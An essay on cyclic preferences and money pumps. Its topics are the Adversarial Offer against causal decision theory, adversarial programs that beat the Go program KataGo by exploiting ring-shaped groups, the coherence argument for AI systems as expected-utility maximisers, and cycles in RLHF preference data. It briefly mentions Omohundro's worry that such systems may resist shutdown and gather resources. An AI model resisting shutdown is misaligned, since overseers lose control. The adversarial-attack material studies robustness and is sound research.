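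The case grows out of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a being that predicts people's choices with great accuracy offers you two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. In causal decision theory, you judge an action by its effects. Your choice can't change what is already in the boxes, so by this standard you should take both and get $1,000 more than you would from the opaque box alone. In evidential decision theory, you judge an action by what you would expect if you learned that you had chosen it. People who take only the opaque box nearly always find $1,000,000 in it, so by this standard you should take only that box.

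Both theories are versions of expected utility theory. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted the buyer's choice and put $3 into each box she expected him not to buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomise without her foreseeing it.

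Whichever box he buys, she has probably left it empty. It contains $3 only if she was wrong, so on each sale she makes an average of

$1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25

The buyer should apparently walk away, and evidential decision theory tells him to. If he follows causal decision theory, he reasons differently. Let p₁ be his probability that she predicted he would buy the first box, and p₂ the same for the second. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, which gives it a probability of 1 − p₁ of being full, and the second has a probability of 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ can't add up to more than 1, at least one of them is no greater than a half. At least one box is therefore, in his opinion, at least 50% likely to be full, and buying that box is worth at least

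½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50

He buys it. As soon as he has paid, he takes his own choice into account, concludes that the box is 75% likely to be empty, and values it at 75 cents.

The buyer knows how accurate the seller's predictions are, so he hasn't miscalculated the odds as the gambler who expected scissors did. The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer either, because, as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to her sealed.

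So far the buyer loses money only on average, but in a second scenario he is certain to lose it. On Monday he knows that the seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer him the boxes on Tuesday. She offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if he pays her 20 cents. He predicts, as an outsider would, that he will buy a box on Tuesday, that it will probably be empty, and that he will lose 25 cents on average. He can't commit to staying away, so he pays the 20 cents. If he had refused on both days, he would have lost nothing.

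Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a Dutch book, the usual name for a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. Dutch books usually target a person's probabilities and money pumps target preferences, though Rabinowicz treats them as arguments of the same kind. The two-day scheme is also a money pump by the strict definition, because the buyer knew all the offers in advance and paid for something he could have had for free.

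Yet the buyer just prefers more money to less, which involves no cycle. According to the money-pump argument, an agent with cyclic preferences can be made to pay for nothing. It doesn't follow that everyone who pays for nothing has cyclic preferences, and this buyer is a counterexample.

### Can the buyer defend himself?

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies on behalf of causal decision theory, including that nobody could predict such a buyer well enough. But the seller doesn't have to be right 75% of the time. If she is right 55% of the time and puts $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3, the buyer still values one of them at $1.05 or more, and she makes an average of $1 − 0.45 × $2.10 = 5.5 cents a sale. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, where a player also wants to do whatever the other side hasn't foreseen.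 By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of the game against people and reportedly won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a computer program that makes no random choices, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

Tossing a coin that the seller can't predict would protect him, just as the even mixture protects a player. He would pick a full box at least half the time and gain 50 cents or more on average. However, under causal decision theory, tossing the coin can't be worth more to him than buying whichever box he values more highly, so he never prefers to toss it. The seller can also arrange to empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing would then cause him to pay $1 for an empty box, so he chooses without the coin and is predictable again.

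One could also say that causal decision theory was never meant for such odd situations. Oesterheld and Conitzer find this unattractive because the offer so closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show what is distinctive about the theory. They add that we would still want to know how a predictable agent should choose.

The buyer's view of the purchase changes between Monday and Tuesday, but nothing happens in between to explain the change. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay to commit himself to taking one box before the predictor studies him, and would take both boxes afterwards. He can explain this change because he has lost the power to affect what goes into the box. Evidential decision theorists need a similar explanation for a version in which both boxes are transparent, since they would pay to commit themselves before looking and would take both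 boxes after looking. In the two-day scheme, however, the seller has made her prediction before the scheme starts, and the buyer learns nothing new between the two days. He just treats a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow.

Some causal decision theorists would amend the theory. One proposal is that he should choose only an option that still looks best once he knows he will choose it. No option here passes this test. If he knew he would buy the first box, he would prefer the second, and vice versa. If he knew he would buy nothing, he would expect both boxes to be full and would want one. Another proposal, close to resolute choice, is that he should settle the whole plan on Monday and stick to it. This saves him the 20 cents, since refusing everything is plainly better than paying to opt out. It doesn't stop him from buying a box on Tuesday, because the original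 offer involves only one decision, so planning ahead makes no difference. A third proposal is to let him hold a range of probabilities and judge each box by the most pessimistic of them. He would then buy neither box, and he could still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider the offer a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox causal decision theory. Their case is stronger than the familiar complaint that people who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem end up poorer. A causal decision theorist can answer that complaint by saying that the million was never there for him to take, but this buyer could have kept all his money by refusing the offer. But they also say that we need to understand better what schemes with several decisions can show about a theory. Someone who thinks that the causal way of calculating is correct may accept the loss.

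Each amendment changes how the buyer estimates what is in a box or how he turns his estimates into a choice, but he still prefers more money to less.

### The Go program that loses to a bad player

Researchers have observed an example in a contest between computer programs that play Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, plays far better than any human and learned mostly by playing against itself.

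Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat the Go program KataGo. KataGo's strength depends on how many "visits" it makes, roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people, their main adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games. At ten million visits, which can take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

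The adversary is nevertheless bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, played it and won. Wang and colleagues then put it on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. The players therefore form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary. The amateurs' advantage over the adversary may be a little smaller than these results suggest, because the adversary planned its moves as though its human opponents would play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that it would have won many more games with a better model of its human opponents.

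This program is called the "cyclic adversary" because of the shape of the stones it captures. KataGo misjudges large groups of its own stones when they form a ring on the board.

These losses don't show that KataGo's preferences are incoherent. In so far as a Go program has preferences, KataGo ranks positions by its estimate of the chance of winning. Each estimate is a number, so the ranking at any moment can't contain a cycle. But the estimates were badly wrong. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the figure often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. A bettor who relied on those estimates would have paid 99 cents for a ticket worth $1 if KataGo won, when KataGo was winning fewer than 3% of games. He would have lost money because he was wrong about the odds, like the player who expected scissors.

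If we called a program trained to win incoherent whenever it chose a losing move with a winning one available, we would also have to call every blunder incoherent, and every beginner who loses at chess. Calling an agent incoherent would then add nothing about its preferences to what we already knew from the score.

### How exploitable is KataGo?

Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, because that would require finding the best reply to its strategy in a game with about 10¹⁷² possible positions. An adversary's average gain is a lower limit, since the best reply would do at least as well. If we count a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and the players take each colour equally often so that the game is worth zero to both, the adversary gained 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946 a game. By that measure, KataGo at 4,096 visits was nearly as exploitable as a player who always throws rock.

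KataGo's strength against ordinary opponents did not reveal this. The card game Legends of Code and Magic offers a milder example. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents which were closely matched against each other finished 28 points apart against a program that was learning the best reply to each of them. The exact gap is uncertain because each agent was tested this way only once, but a cycle makes such results unsurprising, since two players can draw with each other and still lose to a third by different margins.

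If the fault lies in KataGo's judgement of positions, better training should reduce it without changing KataGo's goal. In December 2022 KataGo's developers began using positions with the troublesome rings as starting points for a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo, even when KataGo made only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and the adversary began to win again.

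In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo that had been given the same kind of practice, and built two defended programs. One went through nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat it and it then learned to beat the adversary. The other used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly, instead of KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up information from small neighbourhoods. The table gives the results of adversaries trained against each version. The December 2023 result at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute that ran the work.

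| Program | Visits per move | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, practice on rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more practice | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

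The rows aren't a fair comparison of the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and some results rest on few games (only 40 for the 17.5%). The defences did help, since adversaries won less often than they had against the undefended program, and some new ones failed against a program that searched more deeply. One adversary won 81% of its games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Even so, Tseng and colleagues found a way to beat every program they tested, often with a small fraction of the computing power used to train it. Most of the successful attacks still relied on rings, but one against the December 2023 version did not, and it won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

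The players in the nine-round experiment formed something closer to a ladder than a cycle. New defences could have produced a cycle by opening holes that old adversaries could use, but on the whole they didn't. Given a modest amount of search, each defended program could usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary could usually beat all the earlier defended programs. The newest adversary was at the top of the ladder, although a human beginner would have had little trouble beating it.

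A mixed network, which alternates the two kinds of layer, has since done better against known attacks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that their measure of how likely an attack was to succeed fell from 70.44% to 23.91% on 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues. KataGo's developers also stopped a known adversary, but a retrained one then got through, so the harder test for the mixed network would be an adversary trained specifically against it. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator still lists circular groups among the things that are difficult for Go programs.

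## Does pressure from adversaries make agents' preferences transitive?

Adversaries kept beating KataGo, so its developers retrained it until the known attacks stopped working. Some writers on AI expect something similar to happen with preferences. They argue that if an AI system has cyclic preferences, someone will find a way to profit from them, and the system or its makers will remove the cycle to stop the losses.

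### The coherence argument

This reasoning belongs to a broader argument, usually called the coherence argument, which has three steps:

1. An agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. It will sometimes do something that is worse than an available alternative in some respect it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems won't pursue dominated strategies.
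3. So sufficiently capable AI systems will maximise expected utility, or at least behave as though they did.

The conclusion worries people because a system that maximises expected utility may have reasons to gather resources and stop anyone from switching it off. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a chess robot that can't win any more games once someone has unplugged it.

Omohundro's simplest example of a dominated strategy is a cycle. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive round in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by her own standards. Adversaries have an incentive to find and profit from such faults, so Omohundro concludes that other agents in an economy push each of us towards rational behaviour. He thinks competing species do the same to one another through natural selection.

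*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives a similar example of a diner with cyclic preferences among three pizza toppings, who pays a penny and ends up with the slice he started with. The essay extends the point from orderings to rates of exchange. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange. She loses 3 apples because, like the currency dealer with inconsistent rates, she buys oranges at 4 apples each and sells them for 2 or 3.

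Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* argues for the second step. If a process of improvement is strong and general enough to remove behaviour plainly worse than some easily computed alternative, it should also remove any incoherence simple enough for a human to predict. A capable system could still have faults that nobody can spot. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* likewise concedes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computing.

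### Is there a theorem behind it?

People often present the link between expected utility and dominated strategies as a theorem. The best-known candidate is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theorem, which states that expected utility can represent an agent's preferences if and only if they meet four conditions. The theorem doesn't involve losses or exploitation.

| Condition | What it requires |
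|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them |
| Transitivity | If she likes X at least as well as Y, and Y at least as well as Z, she likes X at least as well as Z |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she prefers a given chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the gamble is the same |
| Continuity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse |

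To get from this theorem to the coherence argument, we must show that breaking any of the four conditions leads to dominated strategies. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) recognised that a system that developed in some complicated way has no particular reason to obey a list of axioms, so he tried to show that breaking them would leave it worse off. His examples cover circular preferences and losing bets, but not completeness.

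For cycles, the result he wanted is easy to prove. Let a(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y, which is negative if someone would have to pay her to do it. Suppose that no loop of moves can take money from her. If she would pay to move from x to y, and also from y to z, then

a(x, y) + a(y, z) + a(z, x) ≤ 0

Since a(x, y) and a(y, z) are positive, a(z, x) must be negative. She won't pay to go back from z to x, so her preferences among the three don't form a cycle. The proof assumes that she can put a price on every move and that her prices stay the same. It also proves much less than the coherence argument's first step, because an agent can avoid cycles without maximising expected utility.

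An agent's preferences can be incomplete. Suppose a student can't decide between a career in music and one in medicine. If she were indifferent, an extra $100 a year for musicians would make her choose music, but it doesn't. She prefers music with the extra $100 to music without it, and she has no preference between medicine and either of them. Her lack of preference here is called a preferential gap. No utility function can represent it, because the utility of medicine would have to equal two different numbers.

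If the student holds an offer of the better-paid music job, an exploiter could offer to swap it for the medical job, and then to swap that for the music job without the extra $100. She has no preference against either swap, so she might accept both and lose $100 a year. But she might equally well refuse one of them, whereas the professor in the Upfront Money Pump could avoid paying only by acting against a strict preference.

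The student can also protect herself by following a rule that she never takes anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Once she has given up the better-paid music job, she refuses the worse-paid one and stays with medicine. Refusing doesn't go against her preferences, since she doesn't prefer the worse-paid job to medicine.

If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows the offers in advance, the rule never requires her to act against her preferences. It would do so only if she had turned down A and then had to choose between B, which the rule forbids because it is worse than A, and C, which she likes even less than B. By transitivity, she also likes C less than A. Since she knew that turning down A would leave her with only B or C, she would have kept A.

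Some people reply that real agents don't know all their offers in advance. Someone who has turned down two good jobs may later have to choose between slightly worse versions of them, and the rule then forbids both. They add that an agent with a complete and consistent ranking needs no such rule. This is a fair practical reason to expect capable systems to have fewer gaps in their preferences, but it isn't strictly a money pump, because the loss depends on offers the agent couldn't foresee.

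Training may also hide gaps rather than remove them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally collect data on human preferences by making people pick one of two alternatives, without letting them answer that they can't compare the two. A fully rational person can then seem to have limited rationality, and her answers may even look cyclic. If the student has to choose, she may pick music over medicine and medicine over better-paid music, though she can't compare either pair, and then pick better-paid music over music because she prefers it.

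Cyclic preferences are still vulnerable to the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences among three options strictly prefers one option in each pair, so she has no gaps among them that would help her avoid it. But avoiding cycles is less demanding than being transitive. An agent who prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity rely on completeness, so an agent with gaps can resist them.

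### Four meanings of "dominance"

The coherence argument is about dominated strategies, and people also say that paper dominates rock. "Dominate" has at least four meanings in this literature, and under two of them dominance can form a cycle.

| Where the word is used | x dominates y when | Can it form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | x wins against y, always or more often than not | Yes |
| One player's strategies in game theory | x gives her a better result than y whatever the others do | No |
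| Coherence arguments | y is worse than x in some respect the agent cares about and better in none | No, if she ranks each respect consistently |
| Divisions of a payoff | A group that can enforce x would all get more from x than from y | Yes |

Poddiakov uses the word for contests when he writes that intransitive dice stand in "intransitive relations of dominance". Rock, paper and scissors do too.

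Game theorists call the relation in the second row strict dominance. It can't form a cycle, because if x scores more than y against every opponent, and y scores more than z, then x scores more than z against every opponent. *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies* treats domination between one player's strategies as transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, no move strictly dominates another. Paper scores one point more than rock against rock and against paper, but two points less against scissors. If the rules forbid scissors, paper strictly dominates rock, which is why it was the right choice in the game with only two moves.

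Confusing these two meanings of "dominates" leads to absurd conclusions. Someone who hears that paper dominates rock, and that a capable player never uses a dominated strategy, would conclude that a capable player never throws rock. The same reasoning would rule out paper and scissors too.

In coherence arguments, "dominated" describes what an agent gives up by her own standards. None of the professor's three contracts dominates another, because each has either a better title or a better salary than each of the others. The contract she ends up with after paying the dean is dominated by the one she started with, since it has the same title and leaves her with less money. "Dominated" can't just mean that she prefers another contract, because then all three would be dominated and she would end up with a dominated contract even if she turned the dean down.

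Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave the word its remaining meaning in their work on games where players can form alliances. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carl have $90 to divide, and any two of them can impose a division.

| Division | Ann | Beth | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | $60 | $30 | $0 |
| **Y** | $0 | $60 | $30 |
| **Z** | $30 | $0 | $60 |

Beth and Carl both get more from division Y than from division X, so Y dominates X. Z dominates Y because Ann and Carl get more from Z, and X dominates Z because Ann and Beth get more from X. Domination therefore forms a cycle, even though each person just wants more money. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 23* (2010) notes that we wouldn't like such cycles in individual decisions, but that this kind of domination concerns groups.

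Poddiakov quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's description of what transitive domination would be, and calls it a transitivity law or axiom that intransitive dice violate. In the original, the quoted words are about ways of dividing a payoff, and they begin with "if it were true that". Von Neumann and Morgenstern explain how easy it would be to find a best division if domination were transitive. They then say that it isn't, and mention the strength of chess players in a tournament as another intransitive relation. So the quotation doesn't express a rule about preferences, and von Neumann and Morgenstern would have expected the dice to violate it.

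### Will agents in a cyclic contest acquire cyclic preferences?

Strategies often form cycles, but an agent can master them without coming to have cyclic preferences. A good player of rock-paper-scissors needs to know which shape beats which and to want to win, but she doesn't need to like paper better than rock.

The inference would work if the agent ranked the things it ends up with by which would beat which. The investor who follows the probable-winner rule ranks the portfolios she will own this way. Competing does not make an agent adopt her rule, and the broker, who does compete, can make the same picks without it.

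An agent might also have cyclic preferences if a contest among its parts settles them. Omohundro says that irrationality in a whole system often comes from conflict between parts that are each rational. Suppose Ann, Beth and Carl each head a department in a firm that divides its budget by majority vote. The firm starts with budget X. A consultant offers to arrange a vote for Y if the two departments that gain from it each pay him $1, and both agree because they will gain $30. He then does the same for Z, and again for X. If the departments treat each vote as the last, the firm ends up with its original budget and has paid him $6. If we treat the firm as a single agent that prefers whatever the majority prefers, its preferences are cyclic, although each department head only wants a bigger share.

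### Do cycles among strategies refute the norm of transitivity?

Poddiakov comes closest to saying so. He disagrees with Steven Pinker, who calls intransitivity "the epitome of irrationality" in his book *Rationality* (2021). As a counterexample, Poddiakov composed four chess positions. White's position A is preferable to Black's B, B to White's C, C to Black's D, and D to A. By "preferable" he means that a player should choose the position if he can. He also asks whether transitivity might be like Euclid's fifth postulate, which mathematicians once took for granted and then learned to do without.

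The chess positions are counterexamples to the norm only if it applies to every relation in which one thing is better than another for some purpose. Some people do state it that broadly, and their version is wrong. But the positions do not count against a norm about how one agent ranks final outcomes, because the chess player wants to win whichever side he takes.

Poddiakov doesn't reject that norm outright, since he defends intransitive choices only where the options have no objective order. But the professor's contracts fit neither of his two kinds of options. They have no objective order, since a higher rank comes with a lower salary, and they don't beat each other in any contest either. The case against her preferences is that she would pay and get nothing in return, and intransitive chess positions have no bearing on that.

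### Do opponents who punish predictable play punish cyclic preferences?

An opponent can profit from a player whose throws he can predict, but it doesn't follow that he can profit from her cyclic preferences unless they make her throws predictable. The fruit lover had cyclic preferences, but her opponent couldn't exploit her in the game because she picked her throws by rolling a die.

Suppose a player has cyclic preferences. She likes paper better than rock, scissors better than paper and rock better than scissors, and she cares more about these preferences than about the $1 stake on each round. She always replaces her last shape with the one she likes better, so after rock she throws paper, then scissors, then rock again. An opponent who notices can throw scissors, rock and paper in turn and win every round. After a hundred such rounds, the player has lost $100.

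Her cycle does help the opponent here, but a player with transitive preferences who likes rock best will throw rock every time and lose just as much. Both lose money because they care more about the shapes than about winning, and their throws follow a regular pattern as a result. Under pressure from such an opponent, they would learn to randomise or to care less about the shapes, and either change could leave any other cycles in their preferences intact.

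### Is an agent that keeps changing strategy incoherent?

Populations can cycle through strategies when every player just wants to win. Suppose many players are paired at random in each period to play rock-paper-scissors. After each period, a random half of them switch to the shape that would have done best against the current mix.

| Period | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
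| 1 | 60% | 20% | 20% | Paper |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% | Scissors |
| 3 | 15% | 30% | 55% | Rock |
| 4 | 57.5% | 15% | 27.5% | Paper |

Rock is the most common shape at first, then paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each player who switches has a good reason to, given what the others have just played.

People in laboratories behave in much this way. Poddiakov describes an experiment by Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2014) on games with three strategies in which the best replies form a cycle. When subjects adjusted their strategies continuously but slowly, the mix of strategies in the population went through distinct cycles. The size, frequency and direction of these cycles agreed with standard models of learning. In such models, people move towards whatever is paying better at the time, so the cycles can arise without anyone having cyclic preferences.

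We can infer incoherence from a change of strategy only if we know that the agent's beliefs and circumstances stayed the same and that she cares about the strategies themselves. Omohundro's driver meets these conditions. Memphis, New York and Chicago are the same on her second trip as on her first, she has learned nothing new about them, and her preferences are about which city she is in, yet she sets off again. In the population of players, by contrast, the mix of opponents is different every time someone switches strategy.

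### What do adversaries select for?

As Omohundro says, adversaries who can offer an agent repeated trades put pressure on cyclic preferences. The strength of that pressure depends on how much the adversaries can take. Suppose two groups of traders start with equal wealth and both earn 5% a year, but exploiters take 1% of wealth each year from the group with cyclic preferences. That group's wealth then grows by about 4% a year, and after 70 years it has about half as much as the other group.

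Exploiters also have to find their victims. If one customer in 10,000 has a cycle that a trader could use, and testing each customer costs $1, the trader needs to take more than $10,000 from each victim to profit. People could keep a cycle indefinitely if it is rare or loses them little money.

*Agency and Coherence* suggests that the pressure grows as coherent agents become more common. In an environment of lifeless matter, situations arise at random, and a self-reproducing thing will only occasionally meet one that exposes its incoherence. Coherent agents have a reason to create such situations deliberately. This is plausible while some incoherent agents remain, but an exploiter gains less as victims disappear and may stop looking before finding them all.

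Omohundro himself accepts that economic and evolutionary pressure acts only on faults that competitors are exploiting. In his 2007 talk he described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such cars, males that ignored their reflections would have left more offspring, but it had evolved without them, so selection had not removed the fault.

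He expects a self-improving AI system to do better than evolution, because it can examine its own design and look for every way it might lose resources, including ways nobody has tried yet. In the 2008 talk he added that it would repair these flaws if doing so didn't take too many resources. Others expect ordinary training to have a similar effect, because they think a neural network has to stop going in circles before it can solve hard problems.

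It is hard to say why an agent with cyclic preferences would want to change. The professor dislikes having paid $60 for nothing, but each payment bought something she preferred, so she could count the series as three improvements rather than one loss. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, is by implication indifferent between $1 and $2. It isn't clear why that person should resolve this by becoming more consistent rather than less. The makers of an AI system, however, can change its preferences themselves. A company whose software keeps paying for circular taxi rides will want to stop it, whatever the software's own preferences are.

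Even then, the company only needs to stop the payments. It could train the system to adopt a plan at the start and stick to it, to refuse any trade that returns it to something it has already held, or not to trade at all. Gustafsson objects to the first of these, resolute choice, because the agent has to act against its preferences. His objection bears on whether the agent is rational, but the coherence argument is about how capable systems will turn out, and training could well produce a system that he would criticise. A consistent ranking has the advantage of covering exchanges that the company didn't think of. If the company does remove a cycle among three options, the argument doesn't determine which ranking will replace it. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* counts at least six possible orderings of the pizza toppings, any of which would stop the diner from losing his penny.

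Natural selection can even favour cyclic choices. Suppose a fox needs three units of food from two meals to survive the night. Berries give it one unit with probability 0.9 and two units with probability 0.1. Hunting fish gives two units with probability 0.7, and hunting hares gives three units with probability 0.3. A failed hunt gives nothing. Each place has only two of the three foods, and both are still there for the second meal.

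Where there are berries and fish, starting with berries will probably give the fox one unit, and it should then try for fish. If the berries give two units, more berries are sure to supply the third. Its chance of survival is

0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73

If it starts with fish, it survives only if the first hunt succeeds, because neither food can supply three units in one meal. That chance is 0.70, so it should start with berries. The same method gives the other two results.

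| Foods available | Chance of survival, by first meal | Better first meal |
|---|---|---|
| Berries and fish | Berries 73%, fish 70% | Berries |
| Fish and hares | Fish 58%, hares 51% | Fish |
| Hares and berries | Hares 51%, berries 37% | Hares |

The foxes that survive best choose berries over fish, fish over hares, and hares over berries. If a fox had to eat the same food at both meals, its chance of surviving would be 19% with berries, 49% with fish and 51% with hares, which is a transitive ranking. The choices form a cycle because the value of the first meal depends on what else will be available for the second. Selection that removed all intransitive choices would make these foxes less likely to survive.

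Pressure from others can also change what an agent wants, as in a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman. Suppose a thief can take $10 from a shopkeeper, who can then spend $5 on a punishment that costs the thief $20. A shopkeeper who cares only about money won't punish him, because that would add to her losses, and a thief who knows this will steal. If she wants revenge enough to pay $5 for it, and the thief knows this, he stays away and she keeps her $10. Both shopkeepers have transitive preferences, so the thief's threat favours one set of coherent preferences over another.

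## What does a cycle in comparisons of AI models show?

Researchers make very many comparisons between AI models, and some of these form cycles. What a cycle shows depends on what the researchers compared and who made the choices.

| What the data record | What a cycle in them is | Whose preferences it might reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Models playing games against each other | A cycle of strategies | Nobody's |
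| A judge choosing between models' answers | A cycle in verdicts | The judge's, if a single judge compared the same answers each time |
| A model choosing between outcomes described to it | A cycle in stated preferences | The model's, if its choices are stable |

The Go programs belong in the first row. Such cycles are common enough to affect how developers test their systems. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) describes some of this work. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) found that real games resemble a spinning top, with more cycles among players of middling strength than among the very weak or the very strong. Results against one opponent are therefore a poor guide to a player's ability, so the developers of programs for the video games StarCraft and Dota 2 tested them against many. Nobody could use a cycle like this as a money pump against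 a program, because the cycle doesn't rank anything the program ends up with.

### A consistent judge and three prompts

Most comparisons today are of language models, the programs that chatbots use to answer written prompts with text. Suppose a judge scores three models' answers to three prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **Model B** | 2 | 3 | 1 |
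| **Model C** | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The judge ranks the models A > B > C on prompt 1, B > C > A on prompt 2, and C > A > B on prompt 3. A therefore beats B on two of the three prompts (1 and 3), B beats C on two (1 and 2), and C beats A on two (2 and 3). These results form a cycle, although the judge's ranking is transitive on every prompt.

Nobody can take money from this judge by offering her a cycle of trades among answers to a single prompt, because she gives each answer a numerical score and her payments around the cycle would cancel. If she has to pick one model for all three prompts and cares about the total score, she is indifferent, since each model scores 6. Her preferences among the models would form a cycle only if she followed the probable-winner rule and preferred whichever model won more prompts.

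The cycle also depends on the choice of prompts. If we add a fourth prompt on which she ranks the models A, B, C, then A beats B and B beats C by three prompts to one, but A and C tie. The cycle disappears even though her rankings on the first three prompts haven't changed.

### Pooled human feedback

Now suppose the columns are three people rather than three prompts, and A, B and C are three answers to one prompt. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the voting paradox that Butler and Blavatskyy compared to a single investor's choices. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

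The paradox matters to developers because they train chatbots on pooled human choices, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters see two answers and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score answers in a way that fits these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores r(y) and r(y′) into the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′:

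P(y over y′) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′))

Under this formula, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Two out of three raters prefer A to B, so the odds are 2 to 1 and r(A) − r(B) should be log 2, or about 0.69. The same goes for r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A). These three differences must sum to zero, but here they add up to 2.08. The reward model fits the data best by giving all three answers the same score, which wrongly predicts an even split on each pair.

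*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they contain no such cycle. It also proves that, under mild assumptions, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible answers grows. If three raters each ranked just three answers at random, only 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle. But a language model can give an enormous number of answers to a prompt. We can't tell from the theorem how many cycles involve answers that a chatbot would be likely to give.

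No rater in the example has cyclic preferences, so nobody can run a money pump on any of them. A developer could still lose money by paying to replace one answer with another whenever most raters preferred the new one, as the firm did when it kept voting on its budget.

### Finding the equilibrium of a preference game

One response to these cycles is to stop looking for a single scale of scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced an approach that uses a preference model to compare two answers. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) defines it, this model estimates the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers one answer to the other. Two versions of the chatbot then play a game in which both answer the same prompt and the goal is to give the answer that the rater prefers. Training aims for an equilibrium, which here means a way of answering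 that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other.

For the three answers in the cycle, the equilibrium is to give each of them a third of the time. Against this mixture, answer A wins with probability

⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ⅓ = ½

The first term covers A against itself, which counts as an even split, and the others cover A against B and C. B and C give the same result. The equilibrium is the even mixture, as in rock-paper-scissors. If one answer beat all the others, the equilibrium would be to give that answer every time. In practice, developers also penalise the chatbot for moving too far from a reference model, so training aims for a slightly different equilibrium.

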